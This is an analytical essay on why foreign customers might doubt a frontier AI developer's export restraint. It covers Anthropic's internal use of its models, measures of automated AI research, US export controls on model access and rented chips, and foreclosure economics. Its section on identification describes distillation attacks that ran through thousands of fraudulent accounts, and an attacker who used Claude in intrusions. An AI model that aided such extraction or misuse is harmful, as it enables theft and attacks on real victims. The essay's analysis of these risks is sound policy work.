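# Restricting Foreign Access to Frontier AI While Using It at Home: The Credibility of Export Restraint

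## Restricting a technology that the supplier keeps using

In the spring of 2026, the American AI developer Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview off general sale. It shared the model with chosen partners under Project Glasswing, and Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic files for IPO* that they used it to find and close security holes in software. Anthropic's own staff were also using it for their ordinary work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in a March poll of 130 people from the company's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI model.

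Some developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and their governments deny or limit foreign access to a capability that they still use at home. They may have good reasons. For example, a model that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. But the supplier also gains from being one of the few holders of such a model, so a foreign customer who is told that it is too dangerous to sell has to decide whether to believe that. The credibility of export restraint concerns when outsiders have grounds to believe such a claim.

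### What a developer can sell, and what it does with the same models

A frontier developer can offer three things. It can hand over model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer, and the developer has no practical way to take them back. It can sell model access, keeping the model on its computers while customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). If it owns or leases data centres, it can also rent out computing power, which customers can use to train or run their own models.

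The company also uses the same models internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. Here the term means making a model available for work inside the company that built it, whether or not anyone outside ever gets access. This slightly broader definition is more useful because a company can sell a model to the public and use it internally at the same time.

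AI companies normally use their models internally before releasing them. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes how the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release, with part of that time going to safety tests and refinement. Companies keep some systems internal for longer. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was withholding another model that had performed at gold-medal level on the leading mathematics competition. Google's engineers had an internal-only coding assistant trained on the company's proprietary data.

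Anthropic has published the most about the work such models do, much of which is engineering. In April 2026 Claude, the company's family of models, produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The models also run experiments. With each release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about three times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach four times. The speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code has, so the comparison between models is more informative than the figure of 52 alone.

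In a more open-ended trial, Claude-based agents worked on an AI safety problem: how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible performance in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

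The models still lag in judgment. Anthropic asked its models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, and Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. An inside user of a frontier model therefore has something like a very fast and very productive junior staff, but people still choose the direction.

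In a filing for its planned stock-market listing, which Rai quotes in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude helps to build the next, and that the computing power it spends on internal use was "further strengthening our leadership position". By the company's own account, self-use (the supplier's own use of the capability it restricts) gives it a competitive advantage. It would have that advantage even if safety were its only reason for withholding models from customers.

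### How large the self-use is

As of May 2026, Anthropic credited Claude with more than 80% of the lines of code it merged into production, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By September 2026, according to the listing documents, Claude was writing more than 90% of contributions to the codebase. The 80% and 90% figures may not count the same thing, so they may not show a trend. Infobae, in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic leaves "contribution" undefined, so it could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic's leaders had also given estimates of 90% or more earlier in the year, for a looser count that included scripts and experimental code.

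The volume of code has grown faster than the share. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the filing gives a multiple of more than 45 for code contributed in the third quarter. Anthropic warned that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Rai also reports that, at the prices customers pay, Anthropic's internal use of Claude was worth more each month from April 2026 than the company spent on personnel, excluding stock-based pay, and that the value of that use rose more than 250-fold between January and September. These figures show that Anthropic is among the heaviest users of its own product, but not what it gave up by using it, because they are based on customer prices rather than Anthropic's costs.

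Another measure, Anthropic's index of research automation, rates AI's role in the work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, as Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* About 30,000 agents ran at any one time on the most-used internal platform. Anthropic rated none of the work it measured as fully autonomous.

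It is harder to establish whether all this speeds up AI progress, and the answer changed within weeks. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the results of an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

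The two findings are narrowly compatible, because a 1.9-fold rise caused mostly by AI is still less than a doubling caused by AI, though the interval is wide. METR went further in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), calling it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. On 10 November Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic as basing that decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic still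 judged, with stated uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold. The September finding is therefore no longer an adequate description of the company by itself.

Nearly all these numbers about Anthropic come from Anthropic itself, which was selling shares and a coding product when it published the latest of them. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research in general as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary disclosure by companies. Other developers have published less that can be compared with Anthropic's figures. METR's work is the best outside check so far, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment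 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports two reasons that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave for the redactions. He said the material was commercially sensitive and risked giving other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would make the dangers worse. Both reasons may well be true, but an outsider can't tell how much each one mattered, and the same is true when a developer withholds a model.

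### What export restraint is

Export restraint is a supplier's choice to deny or limit access to a technology for foreign customers it could otherwise serve. The choice need not single out foreigners. Anthropic picked its Mythos Preview partners under what the industry calls trusted access, the release of a capability only to users whom the developer or a government has vetted. American firms outside the group also went without the model, but this was still export restraint towards any foreign firm that wanted it and could have bought it.

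A government order differs from a developer's voluntary restraint. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) examines a case from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. A developer that obeys such an order shows that it follows the law, but gives little evidence of what it would have done without the order. "Restriction" here covers both voluntary and government-ordered limits.

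Export restraint also differs from abstention, where a developer decides not to build or use a capability. A developer that abstains gives up the capability's benefits, so outsiders can infer something from its decision. A supplier that restricts only its exports gives up some revenue but can still use the capability itself.

A company's motives are hardest to judge when it uses a model internally and releases it to nobody. The Indian Express lists three Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. They were unreleased when METR reported, but staff were already working with them. In informal polls and interviews, users of the most capable one estimated their productivity at around 12 times its unaided level. Neither foreign nor domestic customers had these models, so nothing in the company's conduct was specifically about exports.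 This could be the usual testing period or the start of a more permanent restriction, and outsiders can't tell which for months. Stix and colleagues argue that companies may increasingly cut back outside access for competitive gain, because automated research lets whoever is ahead get further ahead. Delaney and Acharya similarly ask why a firm would give competitors the tools that speed up its own research.

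The credibility of restraint also depends on the type of danger the developer cites. Keeping a model from customers reduces the chance that one of them misuses it, but does nothing about misalignment, in which the model pursues aims its developer did not intend, while the model is running inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses harm from internal and external use separately. For the main kinds of misalignment it considers, it rates catastrophic harm from external use as unlikely compared with internal use. A developer with thousands of copies working on its own systems will therefore find it harder to justify not selling the model by citing misalignment than by citing misuse by hackers.

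### Four questions about credibility

"Is the restraint credible?" runs together four questions, and different people need the answers.

The supplier's own government most needs to know whether the supplier can keep foreign users out, because it must decide whether to leave the matter to the company or step in. Even a developer that sincerely tries to restrict access can fail. Customers can hide where they are or buy through a reseller, thieves can copy the model's weights, and a competitor can use distillation, which means training its own model on the restricted model's outputs to acquire some of its ability.

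Whether the supplier will hold back when it could sell matters most to its rivals, meaning other developers and the states that back them. A rival with a comparable model loses sales if it holds back alone, so it will want evidence that the first supplier will keep holding back after a bad quarter or a competitor's launch.

Denied customers and their governments ask whether the supplier is restricting the technology because it is dangerous or because it gives the supplier an advantage. The supplier's own use of the technology bears on this question more directly than on the other three. If they believe the danger is real, they have some reason to accept the restriction and perhaps to adopt similar limits themselves. If they conclude that the supplier is protecting a lead, the sensible response is to build or buy an alternative, and the restriction may then speed up the spread it was supposed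 to slow.

A hospital or ministry that builds its work around a foreign model cares less about why others are shut out than about whether it will lose access too. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access as a privilege that the producing state grants and can withdraw within days, regardless of alliances.

A supplier that can identify and cut off any foreign user within an hour will reassure its own government but give its foreign customers a reason to worry.

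### Why nonproliferation policy is the obvious comparison

Nonproliferation policy aims to stop a dangerous capability from spreading to more holders, usually through export controls, treaties, inspections, and offers of supply to those who accept conditions. Disarmament, a separate aim, removes the capability from those who already have it. Nonproliferation has always involved suppliers that keep the technology, because only they can withhold it. A country with no enrichment plants, for example, has no enrichment technology to refuse. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made this inequality law by recognising five nuclear-weapon states and asking all others to forgo nuclear weapons. Complaints of hypocrisy are therefore as old as the policy, and governments have spent decades working out what the holders owe in return. The comparison with AI is weaker in one respect, which is that an AI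 supplier's lead over the customers it refuses may widen through use alone. Anthropic tells investors that Claude does engineering work on its own replacement, which a stockpile of warheads cannot do.

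## What counts as exporting AI, and who counts as foreign

Restricting foreign access requires deciding what counts as an export and which users are foreign. Both questions are fairly easy for a crate of chips but much harder when a customer in Toronto queries a model running in Oregon, and American officials have answered them differently at different times. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is in charge here and grants licences under the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user or a new use within a foreign country.

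### What crosses the border

A chip is a physical object, so shipping one abroad is plainly an export, and the seller has no practical way to get it back. Even so, enforcement is difficult. Lohn (2026), a researcher at CSET, told a congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of controlled AI chips.

When a company rents out computing power, the chips stay in the data centre, and the customer sends data and programs there and receives the results. The provider can end the rental, but a customer that has trained a model on the chips can download and keep the weights. For years BIS did not regard the rental itself as an export.

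Model weights are a file, so a single transfer exports them permanently. The US government has written one export control specifically for weights but has never enforced it.

With model access, only requests and answers cross the border. The developer can cut a customer off at once, but the customer keeps any answers it has saved, which can be valuable to a competitor for distillation. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export would be the weights, the act of running the model, or the capability itself. The weights do not move, and most of the answers are emails and snippets of code that no government would want to control. That leaves the capability, which is hard to fit into regulations designed for the transfer of identifiable items.

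People can take know-how abroad, so US law treats a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Lohn describes how China has brought experts back through both generous recruitment programmes and coercion. But he points out that the United States has a good record of keeping the foreign talent it admits, and that American policies that repelled such people helped China's recruitment drive. A strict control on foreign staff could therefore send know-how abroad.

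### From the cloud opinions to the Diffusion Rule

BIS set out its old position on remote use in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to an article by the law firm Mayer Brown for Mondaq (2026), they held that letting someone use software in the cloud is not an export as long as no technology or source code passes to the user. BIS took the same view of raw computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes its reason: the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Cloud companies relied widely on the opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in the summer of 2026.

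The reasoning worked well enough when customers rented servers to run payroll. It works less well when a customer can rent enough computing power to train an advanced model, because the customer then has a model the government might have refused to let it buy. The controls on chip sales made this gap more important. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that companies based in China that could not buy advanced chips could rent them in data centres elsewhere, including in parts of Southeast Asia.

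In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers (*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). The rule would not have made renting to those customers an export.

A year later, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and added a control on the weights of closed models, those whose weights are unpublished, if they were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer would have needed a licence to put those weights on a server in a country the rule did not exempt, but not to sell access to the same model running in the United States. BIS was still applying the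 reasoning of its cloud opinions, that there is no export unless an item moves.

No company ever had to comply with the rule. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, it took effect on 13 January 2025, with a main compliance date of 15 May. Pillsbury, another law firm, recounts that Commerce issued a press release on 13 May announcing that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. The text then stayed on the books for 18 months while BIS declined to enforce it. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the press release itself legally counted as a rule. This period was difficult for foreign customers because the published regulation contradicted the government's actual policy, and only the policy had practical effect.

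### The letter of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Commerce sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", an order to a single company that can be issued without public rulemaking. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

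Since the models stayed on computers that Anthropic controlled, the order made sense only if giving someone access counted as an export. According to the Mondaq article, Commerce relied on two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

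Mayer Brown's lawyers object that the statute defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of some item, and that Commerce did not name any item for which the Anthropic models are necessary. They add that even the Diffusion Rule covered weights and not models as such, and that access through an API fell outside export control under all three advisory opinions. They also argue that the military-intelligence regulation is tied to particular countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners whatever their country or occupation. The lawyers accept that the government had a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, given what the models could reportedly do in a cyberattack, but they argue that this worry doesn't support a licence requirement for every foreigner.

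They also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. If BIS already had that power, they argue, Congress would not need to grant it. This alone is weak evidence, because legislatures often pass laws to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have. WilmerHale strengthens the argument by pointing out that BIS itself had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the new authority. The bill has not become law.

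Within two weeks, on 23 June, Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order vacated, The Next Web (2026) reported. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and its argument that the government had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also told the court that each day without the model weakened its ability to survive, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*. The case, *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, raises the question of whether the government can control access to a running model under a law written for exports. In a November discussion of rented chips, WilmerHale still described BIS's authority over remote access as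 unclear.

A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. For the two weeks before that, the order had restricted those staff as well as Anthropic's foreign customers. Controls on chips or foreign customers do not affect a developer's internal work, but a control based on users' nationality also limits which employees can use the developer's own model.

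Even if the government has the authority to restrict a model, it needs a standard for when to do so, and Hoefer distinguishes two. Under an incremental-risk standard, officials ask whether the model gives an adversary something it can't already get elsewhere. Anthropic defended itself on this ground in June, arguing that other models on the market could do the same things. Under a capability standard, a dangerous capability is enough to justify restriction, whatever else is available. This standard is easier to administer, and its justification is that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, but nearly every frontier model has some capability that would qualify. Hoefer criticises officials for choosing between these standards case by case, in private, without publishing which test results lead to which restrictions. Foreign customers therefore have no published standard for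 judging whether the next model will be available to them.

### The compute rule of November 2026

For rented computing power, BIS used a published regulation. It announced the rule on Sunday 15 November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) and filed the text for public inspection on 16 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule was published and took effect on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027. Law firms give different dates for the rule because they refer to different steps in this process. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS is still collecting comments.

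The central provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a new section, 744.24. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The bureau decides applications case by case.

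"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

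A cluster of 750 H100s is small for frontier training. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, it would need roughly ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which the Diffusion Rule began to control a model's weights. The new rule therefore also covers companies that run models for customers or train much smaller ones, and BIS mentions running models as well as training them. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power in a low-volume order without a licence. But the limit applies to a single data centre, or to several that share work as one system, so it does not cap the total a Chinese company can rent from unconnected providers.

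BIS also requires a licence when a customer from an unrestricted country uses the computing power to train or supply models for a restricted company, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. If a data centre starts serving restricted companies years after it bought its chips, the owner or operator must get the licence. Systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops, are exempt as long as the supplier reports the arrangement. Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

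The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had tried a narrower approach in January. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on selling certain chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In return, according to the Federal Register version, buyers had to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. That condition applied only to buyers who wanted a licence, whereas the November rule applies to data centres around the world, including those American companies run abroad.

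Its legal basis looks stronger than that of the June letter, because an American chip did cross a border at some point and the government has long restricted what buyers may do with exported goods. The basis is weakest for chips already installed, because BIS treats a switch to a prohibited use as an in-country "transfer" even though the chip stays in its rack and only the customer changes. WilmerHale adds that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences are supposed to lift. BIS also maintains that an older rule already required a licence in some cases, such as when a restricted company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's statements about such past arrangements open to challenge.

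A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. The requirement does not apply to recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent if the supplier files reports, which are due monthly according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one.

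The rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this removes the control on model weights. General restrictions may still apply if someone sends weights to an embargoed country or a blacklisted company. But after two years of rulemaking, the US had a detailed regulation on rented chips and no longer had a specific one on weights, even though a provider can cut off access to rented chips and nobody can recall weights once they are sent.

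### One engineer under three tests of foreignness

Suppose a Canadian engineer works in California for a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, and she wants to use an American frontier model for her work. Whether she counts as foreign depends on which test applies: her nationality, her location, her employer's home country, or the country where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

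| Test | Where it has been used | Result for the engineer | What the supplier must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | American developers' blocks on use from China; chip licences for the five countries | She may use the model, because she is in California | Where the user is |
| Nationality | The June 2026 letter to Anthropic | She needs to be covered by a licence, unless she is a US permanent resident or protected person | Each user's citizenship and immigration status, and where the customer company was formed |
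| Ownership | Chip controls since 2023; the November 2026 compute rule | Her employer counts as Chinese, wherever she sits and whatever her passport | The employer's chain of owners up to the ultimate parent |

Location is the easiest test to apply, since a developer can estimate it from network and billing addresses. It is also the easiest to evade, and it does not show who benefits from the work. In this case, a Chinese group gets full use of the model through someone working in California.

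Under the nationality test, her employer's status matters as well as her own. A company formed under Singapore law is also a foreign person, so if her employer holds the account, replacing her with an American would not remove the need for a licence. If she holds it herself, an American colleague could do the same work for the same Chinese parent without a licence. Under the ordinary deemed-export rule, releasing technology to her would count as an export to Canada, which needs a licence for relatively few items. The June letter removed that advantage by covering every country. The test also affects American companies that employ foreigners, which is why Legion sued.

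The US government seems to care about whether a Chinese company gains the capability, and an ownership test comes closest to capturing that. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has applied this test to chips since 17 November 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the Diffusion Rule then moved part of the requirement to another section of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule, this left some doubt about whether the requirement still applied in full. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it applied even to subsidiaries outside China. Anthropic uses its own ownership test for Chinese-owned customers.

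Ownership is hard to establish. Akin's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* notes that when BIS corrected its chip rules in 2024, it gave no guidance on how to determine where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A company can have its legal seat in one country, its managers in another and its investors in several. Regulators can also use measures other than the ultimate parent. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any entity at least 50% owned by them, directly or indirectly, then suspended the change for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A firm owned in equal halves by two blacklisted companies would fall under the 50% rule, even if neither counts as its ultimate parent.

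Under the November rule, a supplier also has to ask whether a data centre's customers are under direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. This is broader than the headquarters test used to decide whether a licence is needed. A Singapore firm with a 20% Chinese shareholder might have to disclose the holding and still need no licence.

The location of the hardware also matters. If the engineer's employer rented 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, the operator would need a licence to serve it. If it rented the same chips in California, the rule would appear not to apply, because the chips would never have left the United States. The 2024 proposal on cloud customers would at least have required the American provider to find out who was renting.

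All three tests are better suited to keeping a technology from a rival state than from criminals, because a fraudster in Ohio would pass all of them. If the danger is that someone will use a model to attack hospitals, the supplier has to find out what a customer intends to do and how well the customer protects its account. Vetting for trusted access can cover both without asking about nationality.

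### What identification can achieve

Any of these tests works on customers who answer truthfully. Others can open accounts under false names or buy through a reseller, so that the developer sees the reseller's details instead of the user's. American developers and the Chinese government both block the developers' services in China, but Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who used Anthropic's models in a series of intrusions against real victims.

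The best-known figures on evasion come from Anthropic's *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (February 2026), which accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs at industrial scale. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, including more than 13 million by MiniMax, more than 3.4 million by Moonshot and more than 150,000 by DeepSeek.

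That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could get through in a few weeks. Such users would have been hard to pick out with identity checks on single accounts. A developer has a better chance of noticing thousands of accounts that behave alike, but by then it has already given out many of the answers.

The figures call for some caution because Anthropic made the attribution itself, about competitors, and outsiders cannot inspect the account data. A count of exchanges also doesn't show how much the other models improved. Lohn notes that OpenAI and Alphabet have also accused China of training copies on American outputs. It is uncertain whether this is illegal in the United States, and Lohn finds no clear answer in the laws on computer fraud, digital copyright or economic espionage. Senators introduced a bill on the subject, the Deterring American AI Model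 Theft Act, in April 2026.

The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to settle a particular accusation of distillation. Moonshot released the 2.8-trillion-parameter model on 16 July 2026, and it scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable American models. US officials immediately alleged that Moonshot had trained it on outputs from Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied distilling Kimi K3 from any other model and credited its own innovations. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), which opposes restrictions aimed at Chinese models, calls the allegation technically weak. It quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who objected that, given the timeline, Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher".

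The dates support Lambert's objection. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and withdrew it three days later, so Moonshot had at most 37 days between the first public access and the launch of Kimi K3. Developers normally spend months training a model of that size. Moonshot could have used Fable 5 in a short final stage of training, but that could hardly explain most of what Kimi K3 can do. The objection does not cover older Claude models, which Anthropic had accused Moonshot of copying in February. Moonshot denies copying those too, but its denial alone does not settle the matter. Someone independent would need to see Moonshot's training data or match Anthropic's account logs to it.

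Customers should be easier to identify when they rent large amounts of computing power. A company that wants thousands of chips has to sign contracts, pay large bills and stay for months, which gives the data centre time to ask who owns the company. The November rule gives suppliers a reason to demand customer information from data centres. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough of it, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers must also keep records of the data centre's own checks on its customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A determined buyer can still hide behind a chain of companies, but it has to keep up the deception for the whole rental.

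API access offers no such advantage, because a distiller can spread its requests over many small accounts and needs each account only briefly. Withholding a model from nearly everyone, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, removes most of these opportunities, but it also gives foreign governments more reason to steal the weights. Lohn observed that if China wanted to know what Mythos could do, it would have to steal it. Foreign developers can also catch up lawfully by building their own models. In April, Lohn estimated that Chinese models were about half a year behind the leading American ones, and on 27 July Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 for anyone to download.

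## Whether a developer will hold back when it could sell

A developer that has identified its foreign customers still has to turn them away and lose the sales. A promise not to sell is easy to make while nobody is asking to buy. Other developers and their governments will believe it only if they expect that keeping it will still be in the developer's interest when a foreign customer offers to buy. Economists call this a commitment problem. A government order can solve it by adding penalties for selling, but a developer that holds back voluntarily needs some other reason to keep doing so.

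### The temptation to serve one more buyer

The most useful analysis of this problem comes from the economics of foreclosure, in which a supplier withholds an input from firms that compete with its own business. In the 1970s Robert Bork, Richard Posner and others of the Chicago School doubted that a supplier could gain from this. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) summarises the Chicago argument that a chain of production ending in one product yields one monopoly profit, and that the sole supplier of an essential input can collect all of it through the input's price. On this view, the supplier has no reason to shut out any buyer.

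Hart and Tirole (1990), in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*, showed, however, that the supplier can collect the monopoly profit only if each buyer believes the supplier will limit its sales to the others. Buyers have good reason to doubt that it will.

In a hypothetical example, a company makes a component for 52 a unit and supplies two manufacturers, each of which turns one component into one finished product at no further cost. The product sells for 100 minus the total number of units on the market. The supplier profits most by selling 12 units to each manufacturer. The products then sell at 76, and the supplier charges the manufacturers all their revenue, for a profit of 576. But once the second manufacturer has agreed to pay for its 12 units, the supplier can privately sell 18 to the first. The price then drops to 70, the supplier earns another 36, and the second manufacturer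 loses 72.

The second manufacturer can foresee this, so it rejects the original terms. If the contracts are secret, and neither buyer infers anything about the other's deal from its own, each buys 16 units and the supplier's profit falls to 512. With ten buyers, the profit would be about 190. Even without a competitor, the supplier can't earn the full monopoly profit, because buyers don't believe it will stop selling.

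Patent licences work the same way, as Rey and Tirole point out. A patent holder who has sold a few licences gains by selling another, and early buyers pay less because they know this.

A supplier can try to bind itself with an exclusive contract. Hart and Tirole expect this to be difficult because the favoured buyer cannot easily check the supplier's other shipments, third parties can pass the goods on, and courts have taken a harsh view of exclusive contracts that may shut out competitors. A reputation for restraint can also work if the supplier expects to deal with the same buyers for years. A publicly known limit on capacity can work too, since a supplier with nothing left to sell isn't tempted to supply other buyers. AI developers do face such a limit in computing power, but they are spending heavily to remove it. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's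 long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion.

### When the supplier competes with its buyers

Suppose the supplier in the example buys the first manufacturer. It can now send all 24 units through its own factory and earn 576. If it supplied one more unit to the other manufacturer, the price would fall to 75 and total profit to 575. The supplier no longer needs anyone to trust its promise, because breaking it would reduce its own profit.

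A frontier developer uses its best model to build the next one, and it sells products that compete with those of some of its customers. If it refuses to sell that model to a competing developer, outsiders therefore have more reason to expect the refusal to last than they would if the company only sold models. However, the developer's own use of the model also gives them grounds to doubt its stated reason for the restriction.

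The dispute over chip sales to China shows how the interests of chipmakers and AI developers differ. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes how the Trump administration relaxed its controls on chips such as Nvidia's H200 while putting a 25% tariff on them. Nvidia profits from each chip it sells, and the Chinese AI developers that buy them don't compete with it in chipmaking. Anthropic earns nothing from the sales and may face better-equipped competitors afterwards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the move "crazy" at Davos, Semafor reported. Although Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic, each company took the position one would expect from its place in the market.

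A shortage of computing power gives a developer another reason to keep a model for itself. In a second version of the theory, which Hart and Tirole call "scarce supplies", a supplier that can't make enough for everyone supplies its own manufacturer first once it owns one. The developer likewise has to choose between running the model for customers and running it for its own researchers.

A supplier that competes with its buyers can also lose their business. Rey and Tirole use this risk to explain why AT&T spun off its equipment business in 1995. The regional telephone companies bought AT&T's equipment and were about to compete with it in telephone service, so they had reason to fear that it would favour itself and might have switched to other manufacturers. A developer that withholds its best models gives its customers a similar reason to look for other suppliers.

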